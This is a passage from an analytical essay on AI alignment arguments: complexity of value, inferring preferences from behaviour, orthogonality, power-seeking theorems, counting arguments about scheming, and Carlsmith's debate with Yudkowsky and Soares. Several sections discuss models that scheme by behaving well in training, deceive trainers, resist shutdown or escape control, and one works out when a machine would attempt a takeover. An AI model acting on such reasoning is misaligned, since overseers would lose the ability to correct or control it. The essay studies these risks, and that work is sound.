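Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that designers cannot list everything people care about. The usual argument for this is the complexity of value, the thesis that no short description captures human values. The wiki entry *Complexity of value* on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place, defines the thesis in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given object. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have very low complexity, since a one-line program can print them. A million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because any program that prints them has to contain them.

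The standard illustration comes from Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, which predates his 2009 essay on fragile value. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* imagines an Outcome Pump, a mindless device that makes whatever its user specifies come true. A man's mother is inside a burning building, so he sets the pump to maximise her distance from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the sky. If he rules out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Each patch excludes one bad outcome, and as he adds more, the wish approaches a list of his judgments on every possible course of events. Yudkowsky grants that a brain is finite, so some finite message would describe all the judgments a person would make, but he doesn't expect it to be short. MIRI's 2017 agenda makes a similar point about what a machine's operators intend, citing Yudkowsky's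 *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011).

In a 2024 comment, Yudkowsky guessed that the message would be a few tens of thousands of bits long, and said that any length between a hundred bits and a billion would pose about the same problem. As a placeholder, he used 13,333 bits, which is about 1.7 kilobytes, or the plain text of a 280-word note. Nobody has measured the real length, but even a billion bits is only 125 megabytes, which is small by the standards of modern software.

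Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, explains why the orthogonality thesis alone doesn't show that a good machine would be hard to build. Even if intelligence and goals can vary separately, building one might be easy if the right goal were short enough to type in. The entry denies that it is, but rules out only a simple "non-meta" solution, which leaves room for a short program that learns values from people. Another Arbital page, which Barnett quotes, says that such a program could plausibly be much shorter than the values themselves, though nobody had proposed a workable one by 2017.

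LessWrong also infers from the high complexity of human values that a random AI is very unlikely to maximise them. If a machine's values were set by 13,333 coin flips, the chance of an exact match with ours would be less than 1 in $10^{4000}$. This inference bears on the claim that machine preferences are independent of human ones, and it holds only to the extent that training resembles flipping coins.

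### Whether a long description can be learned

The length of something's description doesn't determine whether it can be learned. English spelling takes a long description because thousands of words follow no rule, yet most children learn it. A good cipher is a short program with a short secret key, but nobody knows a practical way to predict its next output from the previous ones.

A standard result in learning theory gives the relationship more exactly. Suppose a rule with a description of $k$ bits sorts cases into good and bad, and a learner finds some rule of that length that fits all the examples it has seen. To be wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of new cases, except with probability $\delta$, it is enough to have

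$$m \ge \frac{k\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

examples. With 13,333 bits, and with $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both at 1%, this comes to about 925,000 examples. With a billion bits, it comes to about 69 billion. These are large numbers, but they grow only in proportion to the length of the description, and developers already train language models on trillions of words.

The result holds only under certain conditions, and these give a pessimist a stronger argument than the length of the description does. The new cases must come from the same source as the examples, the labels must be right, and the learner must be able to find a rule that fits, which can be infeasible, as the cipher shows. Also, 99% accuracy is an average, so the learned rule can still make a disastrous mistake in exactly the case that a powerful optimiser would choose, as the 100-outcome machine showed.

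### Faces and futures

Nobody can describe human faces in a few rules, for example, but neural networks learn them well. Grace shows eight computer-generated portraits, taken from a website without cherry-picking, and all of them look like ordinary people, though she admits she once saw a face made of neon green goo.

A different comparison, from LessWrong, is that dialling nine of the ten digits of a friend's phone number correctly doesn't reach someone 90% similar to your friend. Similar phone numbers belong to unrelated people, whereas a face with slightly wrong proportions is still a face. Values are probably more like phone numbers when written by hand in code and more like faces when learned by a network. Grace considers small errors in learned values, such as a slightly different concept of justice or a little too much concern for satisfaction relative to joy, and can't think of a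 convincing case where one would be catastrophic. Neth's example, where doubling a weight did little harm, fits Grace's suspicion, though returns in that example diminish steeply.

She names two things that could widen the gap between people's values and the ones a machine learns. The first is a limited number of examples, which more data would fix. She adds that people seem to learn their values partly from examples too, so human values may vary for the same reason. The second is that training might accidentally produce a system that has quite different goals while pretending to have the intended ones. More data wouldn't necessarily help with that, but this worry is about the machine's goals, since such a system would have learned human values well.

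The comparison with faces is weaker for whole futures. Anyone can spot a misplaced eye, and a photograph of a real face is a correct example whether or not anyone judges it. We have no collection of real futures, sorted by how well they turned out, to train a model on. People would have to judge futures from descriptions, and their judgments about values are unsteady even on familiar matters. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, cite a study in which people's assessments of their own values changed with the order of the questions. Collecting more answers averages out this variation, but it doesn't correct a mistake that nearly everyone makes.

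How much this matters depends on what the judgments are for. People can reliably tell a flourishing world from a dead one, and Yudkowsky's minimum standard, which Barnett quotes, is only that an AI should not "disassemble literally everyone". A rough judge can apply that standard to a plan whose consequences it can see, but is much less adequate if a machine searches all possible futures for the one that scores highest. The website produces typical faces rather than searching for the most face-like image possible.

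### Many preferences fit the same behaviour

Everyday choices seem to be better evidence of people's preferences than opinions about the far future, because people make thousands of these choices and have to live with the results. But an observer can't tell which ones were mistakes.

Armstrong and Mindermann make this precise by splitting a person into two parts. A reward function $R$ says how much the person likes each action in each situation. A planner $p$ turns a reward function into behaviour, and it contains all of the person's skill, habits and biases. The behaviour itself, $\pi$, says what the person would do in every situation, so

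$$p(R) = \pi$$

The machine sees $\pi$ and wants to know $R$. Take Omar, who drinks tea at home. He also goes to a café where the waiter always recommends coffee, and there he orders coffee. Each row of this table fits everything he does:

| What Omar likes | How he chooses | Best drink to give him at home | Best drink to give him at the café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea, everywhere | Takes what he likes, but gives in to waiters | Tea | Tea |
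| Coffee, everywhere | Takes what he dislikes, but gives in to waiters | Coffee | Coffee |
| Tea at home, coffee at the café | Always takes what he likes | Tea | Coffee |
| Coffee at home, tea at the café | Always takes what he dislikes | Coffee | Tea |
| Both equally | Follows fixed habits | Either | Either |

Suppose the top row is correct. The row below it reverses the sign of both the reward and the planner, as in the noisy-choice formula, so a machine that used that row would predict Omar's orders perfectly but bring him the wrong drink every time.

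Armstrong and Mindermann proved that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour when given that reward function. The proof, which they rightly call trivial, uses a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed behaviour. So if Omar drinks tea, his behaviour alone can't rule out that he wants only to be a champion swimmer and is very bad at pursuing that goal.

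They also cite a result by Everitt and colleagues on how large a loss this ignorance can cause. Whatever a machine does, its loss under some reward function is at least half of the largest loss possible. If it serves Omar tea and he likes only coffee, its loss is the largest possible. Choosing between tea and coffee by tossing a coin would halve the worst-case expected loss, and no other strategy would reduce it further.

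Watching Omar for longer doesn't help, because the theorem already assumes the machine knows exactly what he would do in every situation, including ones that never come up. The theorem therefore supports only the idea that behaviour fails to reveal preferences, not the idea that people are too complicated to predict.

### Why the simplest explanation need not be the right one

The obvious reply to the theorem is that a machine should prefer simple explanations, as scientists do when they choose among the infinitely many theories that fit any set of data. For example, "Omar likes tea" sounds simpler than "Omar is a frustrated swimmer".

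Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this doesn't work. Write $K$ for Kolmogorov complexity. From any planner and reward that fit the behaviour, a short program can produce the behaviour by applying one to the other, so

$$K(\pi) \le K(p,R) + c$$

where $c$ is the length of that short program. No explanation can be much simpler than the behaviour it explains. But some bad explanations are hardly any longer than the behaviour. "He wants to do exactly what he does, and he does it" takes a description of the behaviour and adds one short instruction. So does "he wants the opposite of everything he does", and so does "he wants nothing and acts by reflex". These are the bottom three rows of Omar's table. If the extra instruction also takes at most $c$ bits, all three come within $2c$ of the simplest explanation possible.

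Choosing the simplest account doesn't determine the sign of the reward either. Negating both the reward and the planner leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the description, so the true account and its reverse are about equally simple.

They also argue, though they don't prove, that the true account is considerably longer than the bad ones, because it has to specify which parts of the behaviour are mistakes and how large those mistakes are. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for goods, seemingly more for chocolate than for wine. A true account of those people would have to include the size of the effect for each product. The account of Omar needs only one extra fact, that giving in to the waiter is a weakness and not a change of taste. Even if the argument about length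 is wrong, simplicity still wouldn't distinguish his liking for tea from an equally strong dislike.

This argument assumes a "reasonable" programming language. How simple a description is depends on the language it is written in, and someone could design a language in which the true account of human beings is a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as rigged. They are right to do so for a general measure of simplicity, but a machine doesn't have to start from one.

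### Adding assumptions about how people err

People routinely work out what others want, and they often agree. The theorem applies to people too, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share what they call normative assumptions about what counts as wanting something and what counts as a mistake. They hope that a few of these assumptions, together with enough data, would let a machine infer the rest.

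The most common assumption is the noisy-choice formula introduced at the beginning. It selects the row in which Omar likes coffee at the café, because he orders it there every time and random noise would not produce the same mistake every day. Other researchers have also modelled specific weaknesses, such as short-sighted planning, and inferred them together with the preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann also see promise in a method that starts close to the noisy-choice formula and then adapts to the systematic errors in the data.

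Another approach is to look at how a person decides. In one example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house that loses only if he has both of the remaining tens. She can call or fold. She may want his money, or she may want to seduce him by letting him win. In this hand, the two rewards are exact opposites. She calls. If she worked out the odds from the cards, she wanted the money. If she called because Bob's confidence made her think she would probably lose, she wanted to seduce him. With a computer program, one could check which calculation took place, provided that its variable names mean what they appear to mean, but nobody knows how to read a brain that way.

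Writing may be the most practical source of assumptions, because people write constantly about their own and each other's mistakes. Omar might write to a friend that he only orders coffee there because he can't say no to the waiter. A network trained on a lot of such writing might learn to treat human-like explanations as the simple ones, much as they would be in the rigged language that Armstrong and Mindermann exclude.

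Strictly speaking, this doesn't escape the theorem, because writing is behaviour too, and someone who always did the opposite of what he wanted might also write the opposite. The machine still needs an assumption, such as that people who complain sincerely about their own choices are usually right. But that assumption is short and hardly anyone would dispute it, and the theorem doesn't show that supplying one is difficult.

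How to infer preferences when people's own judgments conflict or are mistaken remains an open question. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite research in which people disagreed about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people break the usual consistency rules. Some of them changed their minds after hearing an argument. People also tend to overlook their own biases. A machine that copies human judgment would copy these disagreements and errors too. Inferring preferences is also harder when the machine has influenced the choices it learns from. A system that shows people manipulative advertisements may infer from the resulting sales that they love the products, while still forecasting sales accurately.

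### What GPT-4 changed

Barnett's essay used this theory to argue about who had predicted what. He thought later models could supply an explicit function, which would solve what MIRI's writers called the value identification problem. He separated this problem from getting a machine to understand values, because such a machine might lie or stay silent, whereas the function would rate any outcome on request.

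*Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* collects evidence that MIRI's writers considered this problem hard in its own right. Nate Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, he discussed the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called this "pretty realistic" as a fictional depiction of AI, and said the first difficulty was that the broom's objective left out other things Mickey cared about. GPT-4 usually does what people mean, and Barnett doesn't expect near-future systems to fail dramatically at filling cauldrons. He concludes that complexity of value is a reason to have machines learn values instead of coding them by hand, but is little evidence about whether alignment is hard.

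Yudkowsky replied in 2024 that Barnett's side had misread the burning-building essay. He said that the Outcome Pump isn't an AI, and that he would have used one if he had wanted to write about what AIs fail to understand. He was writing about how much information has to get into a system's preferences, and he said the essay doesn't claim that getting it there is difficult. The essay leaves open the possibility that people could do it by typing in 13,333 yes-or-no answers.

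The two sides also disagree about what Rob Bensinger of MIRI meant by his 2013 slogan that the genie knows but doesn't care. Many readers take it to mean that a machine would understand an instruction and ignore it. Barnett thinks Bensinger was describing a machine that cares a great deal about the function its programmers gave it, but not about what they meant by it. A more accurate function would remove much of the danger on Barnett's reading, but hardly any on the other.

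Barnett seems right about the history, since Soares's talk treats writing the objective and getting a machine to pursue it as separate, important tasks. Yudkowsky is right that good answers about burning buildings don't show what a system would do with great power. Such answers are strong evidence against the claim that machines can't model human preferences, if modelling means predicting them, and against the idea that nobody could get a machine to rate ordinary outcomes usefully. But we can't infer much from them about whether the ratings would stay reliable in a hard search for the highest-rated outcome.

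Barnett quotes Bensinger admitting that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI to handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 before it could match people in general science. In 2010 Yudkowsky had endorsed a remark that controlling Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". One reply to Yudkowsky points out that understanding arrived before dangerous abilities, so designers can now try to train systems towards what people want while the systems are still fairly weak. If the two had arrived together, designers would have had no time to do this. The same reply warns that a system might meet the training target either by caring about what people want or by deceiving its trainers.

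Supporters of Yudkowsky's position give two reasons why caring might be harder to produce in a machine than understanding. First, a machine with a poor grasp of psychology makes visibly bad predictions, but it can predict well without caring about human welfare. Second, designers can give a machine good habits of reasoning and let it discover complicated facts for itself, but there is no similar shortcut to complicated preferences. On this view, a machine can learn what humans value, but the complexity of those values multiplies the work of instilling them. Critics answer that designers choose what training penalises, so it can correct bad conduct as readily as false beliefs. Barnett made a related point a year after his essay, when he restated his argument in terms of models' behaviour and said that they usually carry out instructions as the user intended.

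### Whether values are a utility function at all

Barnett and Yudkowsky both describe human values as a function that a machine could learn or be given. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this is a mistake, partly because preferences leave out the meaning of what people value, such as whether a hospital visitor came out of kindness or in hope of an inheritance. A defender can include the motive in the description of the outcome, but must already know that motives matter. If most values are implicit, as *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* holds, there will be many such details that nobody thinks to include.

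Their other objection is that some values may be incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures both. In a test philosophers use for this, Ana can't decide between a career in law and one in music, and a slightly higher salary in law wouldn't decide it for her. If both careers had the same utility, the raise would make her prefer law. If they had different utilities, she would already prefer one of them. Neither is the case, so no single utility function fits her preferences.

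A set of several functions can fit them. Say that Ana prefers one option to another only when every function in the set ranks it higher:

| Option | Function 1 | Function 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Law with the raise | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Music | 0.80 | 0.30 |

Both functions score the raise as an improvement, but they rank music differently. A machine could learn both, so incommensurability makes values longer to describe but not impossible to learn. It is harder to say what the machine should do when the functions conflict, because if it maximises either one, it makes a decision that Ana has not made.

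Some preferences are circular, and it isn't obvious how to make them consistent. Grace describes an agent that prefers apples to bananas, is indifferent between bananas and oranges, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. The agent notices a conflict in how it treats oranges and pears and decides to value them equally, but its preferences are still circular. A machine that made someone's preferences consistent in order to satisfy them would have to choose which comparison to give up, and that choice affects what the person gets.

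Describing the options more finely can always restore a utility function. For example, "apples when the alternative is bananas" can count as a different outcome from "apples when the alternative is pears". But because this works for any behaviour, it leads back to the account on which Omar wants exactly what he does. Such a function is useless to a machine meant to help people do better than they would on their own.

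Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would prefer to align AI systems with norms suited to their roles, such as general-purpose assistant, and have the people affected negotiate those norms. These systems would need to model less of what people want, just as a good accountant doesn't need a complete theory of what her clients want from life. An incomplete objective could still be unsafe, however, because Neth's argument doesn't require a utility function.

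### Agreeing on many objectives at once

Negotiating norms takes communication. Aran Nayebi's 2025 paper *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* studies how much is needed to reach agreement. In his model, $N$ agents, both human and machine, exchange messages about $M$ objectives. They succeed if, with probability at least $1-\delta$, their estimates on every objective end up within $\varepsilon$ of each other. Nayebi proves a lower limit on the communication this takes in the worst case. The limit rises with the number of objectives and agents, however intelligent or rational the agents are. He concludes that trying to encode all human values at once is a mistake, and that designers should choose a smaller set of objectives and decide which come first.

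If one person gives one machine a number between 0 and 1 for each of 10,000 unrelated objectives, recording each number to within 0.05 means distinguishing ten intervals, which takes about 3.3 bits. The total is about 33,000 bits, or four kilobytes, which anyone could send in an instant. This is the same order of magnitude as Yudkowsky's guess. The time people would need to work out their answers and the number of people who would have to agree with one another are more serious obstacles.

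The number of possible states of the world is another obstacle. Nayebi gives methods that reach agreement, but they take longer as the number of states grows. A world described by only 30 yes-or-no features has about a billion states, and agents that had to consider each one separately would take impractically long to agree.

These are worst cases, in which learning about one objective doesn't help an agent learn about the next. Human preferences are more closely related than that. Once a machine knows that Miriam wants to avoid the flu, it can guess what she thinks about vaccinations, crowded trains and a coughing colleague. Complexity of value limits this kind of inference, because a few facts about Miriam will never determine all her other preferences.

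## Arguments that machine preferences would be unrelated to human ones

A machine might know everything a person wants without wanting any of it itself. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the orthogonality thesis its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012). The thesis holds that, with some caveats, more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. His best-known example is a superintelligent machine that only wants to make as many paperclips as possible.

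In the full statement of the orthogonality thesis, which *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* quotes, Bostrom writes only that intelligence and goals "could in principle be combined" in nearly any way. He doesn't give the probability of any combination. Similarly, a car maker could in principle paint its cars any colour, but most cars are white, black or grey because buyers order those colours.

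*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* rejects the thesis because it assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values. The paper argues that what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so evolved intelligence comes with values built in and the paperclip scenario is highly unrealistic. This is a reasonable point about how minds arise, but it doesn't show that a paperclip maximiser is impossible or that a machine's built-in values would be human ones. By the same reasoning, those values would depend on what the machine needed in order to do well in training.

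Tarsney gives the thesis a modest role in the argument that machines could be dangerous. The thesis implies that a very capable machine won't necessarily care about human welfare. The argument also needs reasons to think that machines would have bad goals by default, and that designers couldn't be confident they had removed those goals before deploying the machine.

### Agents with randomly drawn goals

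Judging which possible goals are likely requires a probability distribution over goals, and theorems about power-seeking use such distributions. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2019) studies agents that move through a finite set of states and collect a reward in each one. It examines what holds for most ways of assigning the rewards, treating an assignment and its reshuffled versions alike. If the options after one action include a copy of the options after another, then under most distributions the agent has at least as much power after the first action.

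Suppose an agent can let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and pick any of nine others. If every ordering of the ten outcomes is equally likely, there is a 90% chance that the agent's favourite requires staying on, even though nobody gave it a desire to survive.

Tarsney proves more general results about agents with "randomly generated" utility functions, drawn as described at the beginning. The most important condition here, which he calls symmetry, is that the distribution treats all outcomes alike.

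Tarsney defines power as the range of lotteries an agent can bring about, where a lottery gives each outcome a probability. If one situation offers every lottery that another does and more, a random agent is more likely than not to choose it. If it extends the range in every direction, the agent chooses it with probability 1. An agent that survives can usually do nothing and get whatever would have happened without it, so these results partly explain why agents with very different goals would want to survive. Tarsney applies similar reasoning to information and, more tentatively, to money and computing power.

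But most real choices gain an agent some options and lose it others, and Tarsney proves that no ranking by power can predict a random agent's choice in every such case. For example, suppose an agent faces two buttons and ten possible outcomes. The red button rules out one outcome of the agent's choice and picks at random from the other nine. The blue button gives one outcome of the agent's choice a 3 in 12 chance and each of the others a 1 in 12 chance. An agent that values nine outcomes at 1 and the other at 0 expects 1 from red and 0.92 from blue, so it prefers red. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the other nine at 0 expects 0.11 from red and 0.25 from blue, so it prefers blue. A symmetric distribution over preferences could produce mostly agents of either kind, so symmetry alone doesn't determine which button a random agent would probably choose.

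Power predicts behaviour better when an agent is close to gaining absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. Almost any agent would be tempted by that, unless it already expected to do very well or would have to give up a great deal to try. In a world where many parties hold power and nobody can hope to dominate, Tarsney thinks the results may predict little, because seeking power carries risks and rules out other things an agent might like, such as a quiet life.

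The symmetry condition assumes that machine preferences are unrelated to human ones, so none of this is evidence that they are. Suppose people score three outcomes 0, 0.5 and 1, and a machine assigns the same three scores in a random order. The correlation between the machine's scores and people's is 1 in one of the six possible orders, 0.5 in two, −0.5 in two and −1 in one, so the average is zero. This average is zero for any number of outcomes. Tarsney uses the random draw only to represent ignorance, and says it is unclear whether alignment will be hard. If designers trained the agent in the earlier example to accept being switched off, the ten outcomes would no longer be equally likely to be its favourite, and the 90% figure would not apply.

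### Counting possible goals

A less formal argument is that there are vastly more goals unrelated to human welfare than goals that favour it, so a machine we know nothing else about probably has an unrelated one. This counting argument relies on the principle of indifference, which assigns possibilities equal probability when nothing is known to favour one of them.

The rule is flawed because its answers depend on how someone lists the possibilities. In Bertrand's paradox, the classic example, an equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners on the edge, and someone draws a random chord, which is a straight line between two points on the circle. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if they pick the two endpoints at random, 1/2 if they pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4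 if they pick the chord's midpoint at random from inside the circle. Each method treats a different set of possibilities as equally likely, and the problem doesn't specify which method is right.

Preferences raise the same difficulty. Suppose human utility is again the sum of ten features that vary independently and by the same amount. Here are four ways to draw a machine's preferences "at random":

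| What one draws at random | Average correlation with human utility |
|---|---|
| A score for each outcome | 0 |
| A weight between −1 and 1 for each of the ten features | 0 |
| A weight between 0 and 1 for each of the ten features | about 0.87 |
| One author of the training data, whose preferences the machine adopts | The same as between that author and people in general |

The last two rows depend on quite optimistic assumptions, but the first row also depends on the strong assumption that no process links the machine's goals to the people who built it.

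Belrose and Pope argue against this style of reasoning in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They respond to a version that Carlsmith discussed in an earlier report on scheming, which is when a model behaves well during training so that it can pursue its own aims later. According to this version, training seems more likely to produce schemers because many different goals could motivate a schemer, whereas a model that does well without scheming needs fairly specific goals.

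Belrose and Pope parody this argument by using the same reasoning to conclude that training should nearly always produce useless networks, because many more functions memorise the training examples and fail on everything else than capture the pattern behind them. In one of their cases, a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 solved problems. About $10^{430{,}096{,}561}$ functions fit all 992, and almost none of them get even half of the other sums right, but the network still learned to solve new problems.

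Goldstein and colleagues, whom Belrose and Pope cite, found that networks can represent the bad functions. By rewarding failure on new cases, they produced networks that were nearly perfect on the training examples and close to chance on new ones. These networks often lay close to the good ones that ordinary training finds. In one experiment, ordinary training passed by many of these bad solutions and reached 98.5% accuracy on new cases.

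### What the count leaves out

Some defenders of counting reply that they meant to count parameter settings, not functions. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a network that its behaviour depends on, and some functions correspond to far more settings than others. Some evidence suggests that a function's share of the settings predicts how often training produces it, so settings are a better thing to count. But nobody knows how to estimate the share of settings that produce a schemer, or a machine that is indifferent to people.

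Another defence is that the method of counting hardly matters, because friendly goals would occupy a tiny part of almost any space of goals that was not chosen in advance to favour them. Critics object that this counts the methods of counting and treats them as equally likely. They argue by analogy that perhaps very few of the possible genomes for a creature at least as intelligent as a mouse produce legs, yet most such creatures have legs because legs are useful.

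The addition network shows that counting possibilities can be very misleading. Choosing one table of sums out of all possible tables takes about 1.4 billion bits of information, and 992 solved problems supply only about 14,000. The rest came from the network and the training method, which strongly favour regular functions. If training favours friendly goals in a similar way, their rarity is no great obstacle. The real disagreement is over whether training does favour them, which counting possible goals can't settle.

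Belrose and Pope also argue that goals are the wrong things to count. They think a trained network is more likely to learn many habits suited to different contexts, and that "goal" is our summary of the resulting behaviour. Pessimists, by contrast, often picture a machine that stores its goal separately from the mechanism that pursues it. If Belrose and Pope are right, evidence about how networks' behaviour generalises is also evidence about their goals.

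In their example, a hospital system drafts many operation plans and picks the one that a network trained on past cases rates least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. They expect that a wider search would find plans that the network wrongly rates as safe, such as having staff clean the operating room forever and never operate. It would not find a plan to blackmail the hospital, because blackmail isn't what distinguishes safe plans from risky ones in the training data. This is a good argument against scheming in that system, but the search could still leave patients untreated.

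Carlsmith prefers a weaker version of the counting argument. Since there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still score well, he gives the possibility substantial weight until someone explains why training would avoid it. Belrose and Pope reply that people once said the same about memorisation. The comparison is imperfect because testing a network on new problems immediately reveals memorisation, whereas a schemer would try to pass the test. It is therefore too strong to say that the count provides no evidence. It gives people a reason to look for an explanation of good behaviour, but very little guidance on how likely bad goals are.

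### The analogy with evolution

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares rely more on a claim about how training works than on counting. Carlsmith reconstructs their argument in three steps. First, current techniques will give machines a tangle of strange drives that happened to produce rewarded behaviour. Second, the world such a machine most wants will be basically worthless to people. Third, a superintelligent machine will be able to take over and get what it most wants.

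Their main evidence that machines would have strange drives is human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever spread our ancestors' genes, and it produced people who want sex and sweet, fatty food. For most of history, those desires led to children and survival. Then people invented contraception and ice cream, which made it obvious that they had never wanted to spread their genes as such.

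The analogy to evolution shows that selecting for one thing can produce a mind that wants another, but not that the two are unrelated. In the conditions our ancestors faced, human desires matched genetic success fairly well, since people wanted to eat and to keep their children alive, and both helped them pass on their genes. The two diverged when technology gave people new options. Evolution is therefore a rather good example of preferences that match in familiar conditions and diverge in new ones, but a poor example of preferences that are independent across all outcomes.

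Carlsmith points out some differences between evolution and training. Natural selection couldn't have aimed human motives at genetic fitness, because until recently nobody had the concept, whereas training can build on the human concepts that language models pick up early. Developers can also look for bad motives by putting a model in unusual situations and seeing what it does. A researcher who could have tested early humans this way would easily have found that they didn't care about fitness for its own sake.

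Carlsmith also thinks the misbehaviour known when he wrote, in November 2025, didn't look much like the pursuit of alien goals. Models that deceived people or resisted shutdown mostly did so to finish a task, to be helpful or harmless as they understood it, or because they had taken on another recognisable persona. He adds that this could change quickly.

### Where a correlation could come from

Human writing, from which models learn concepts, is the most obvious source of resemblance between human and machine preferences. Training experiments can investigate how much those concepts shape a model's preferences, and measurements of the model's choices can test whether those preferences resemble human ones.

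Companies also select models deliberately. They want products that customers like, and they can withdraw a model that behaves badly. Svarc argues in *Defending Alignment* that the incentives against building machines that want to destroy humanity should be much stronger than those against building indifferent ones. This seems right about what companies would choose if they could see a model's goals. But they select on behaviour, and a machine that cared only about reward might behave well as long as people controlled the reward. One reader of Carlsmith's essay makes this objection, and adds that it would be unsurprising if the machine stopped behaving well once it was clever enough to escape human control.

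Humans and machines also live in the same world, and Carlsmith suggests that some concepts may be useful to any mind that has to understand it. That would help explain why researchers often find recognisable concepts inside networks, though he warns that they may notice the recognisable ones more easily. Shared concepts make shared preferences possible but don't guarantee them, since a con artist can share his victims' concepts without wanting what they want.

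### Caring about people in the right way

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a machine might end up with some human-like preferences, but they argue in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on their book's website, that this wouldn't help much. A machine may act nicely 95% of the time for many reasons, so they don't think one can infer that it is "95 percent nice" and would leave people a decent share of the future.

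Some people who argue that machine preferences would be unrelated to human ones don't expect a machine to lack only one human value. They argue that engineers skilled enough to get all the others right could almost surely stop the machine until they had finished. They think a machine is more likely to acquire something a little like curiosity or the wish to conserve nature, and apply it in ways people would hate. Just as human conservationists might rid nature of parasites if they could, a machine that wanted to preserve humanity might edit people to suit its other preferences.

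Yudkowsky and Soares also consider a machine with millions of preferences, one of which is for "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish without safeguards, so the first person to wish for humanity's destruction would get it. It might hold people to the moral standards of the 2020s for thousands of years, or count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes. The two writers offer these outcomes as examples of the many ways to care about people badly, not as predictions.

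The form of a small preference matters as well as its content. Suppose a machine divides its resources between people, who get a share $y$, and everything else, which gets $x$, with $x + y = 1$. If it gives people a weight $w$ and both uses have diminishing returns, it might maximise

$$(1-w)\ln x + w\ln y$$

The best choice is then $y = w$, so a weight of one billionth gives people one billionth of the resources. That could be plenty, because Earth receives only about half a billionth of the Sun's light. If the machine instead maximises $(1-w)x + wy$, people get nothing whenever $w$ is below one half. So even a preference with exactly the right content may give people nothing if the machine values each extra unit of resources for its other projects as much as the last.

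In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares concede that designers wouldn't have to load every human value into a machine with the right weight, because they could try to give it the single goal of doing what people mean. This avoids the problem of human preferences being numerous and complicated. They still consider such a goal out of reach for current methods, since the machine would need the right concept of what people are trying to do and would have to accept correction when its designers had made a mistake.

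### Machines that don't need the right final goals

Carlsmith proposes to avoid this narrow target by building machines that safely follow instructions. Such a machine only needs to reject plans for seizing power in the situations it actually meets, even if its reasons are odd.

Carlsmith compares two machines, one that values honesty and another that values "schmonesty", an alien concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. The second machine will eventually do something strange, but it won't necessarily lie in order to take over. People's concepts of honesty also differ in borderline cases, and we often trust people in situations we haven't seen them in. Image classifiers make mistakes that no human would make but still recognise most new pictures of cats. Finding the most cat-like image possible is a much harder test of a concept than sorting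 cats from dogs, and Carlsmith thinks refusing bad plans is more like sorting.

Carlsmith also objects that Yudkowsky and Soares treat one ambitious desire as enough to make a machine attempt a takeover. Suppose a machine values its best law-abiding option at 0.9, a successful takeover at 1 and a failed one at 0, and that its dislike of takeovers reduces the value of trying by 0.05. It will try only if its chance of success is above 95%. If the dislike reduces the value by 0.15, it won't try even when success is certain. Yudkowsky and Soares tend to assume that takeover would be easy and that no such dislike would hold up, in which case almost any ambition would be enough. Carlsmith thinks this is far from guaranteed, especially for machines of intermediate ability whose options people can still restrict.

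One good reply to this is that a machine told to make as much money as possible over ten years, without breaking any rules, has a reason to look for harmful plans that the rules don't cover. Carlsmith calls this one of the central problems with his approach. Another good reply, from a commenter, is that training may give a machine only a shallow rule against certain thoughts, while most of its intelligence goes into achieving results. Carlsmith still calls it extremely dangerous to rely on alien motives in machines smarter than people. He announced in the same essay that he was about to join Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. His disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares is about whether strange motives make disaster nearly certain.

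### Conflict between unrelated goals

Two agents can want completely different things and still come into conflict, because they need the same resources. Suppose people care about how well their own projects go, $g_h$, and about the share of resources they hold, $s$. The machine cares about its own projects, $g_m$, and wants people's share to be small:

$$U_h = g_h + s \qquad U_m = g_m - s$$

If all three quantities vary independently, each $g$ with a variance of 1 and $s$ with a variance of $v$, the correlation between the two utilities is

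$$r = -\frac{v}{1+v}$$

With $v = 1$ the correlation is −0.5, even though the two sets of projects are unrelated. Unrelated final goals can therefore produce opposed preferences over what happens. When resources are plentiful or the parties can share them, $v$ is small and so is the conflict. Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering a pizza who would all go along with anyone's suggestion, so each has absolute power over the toppings without making the others worse off.

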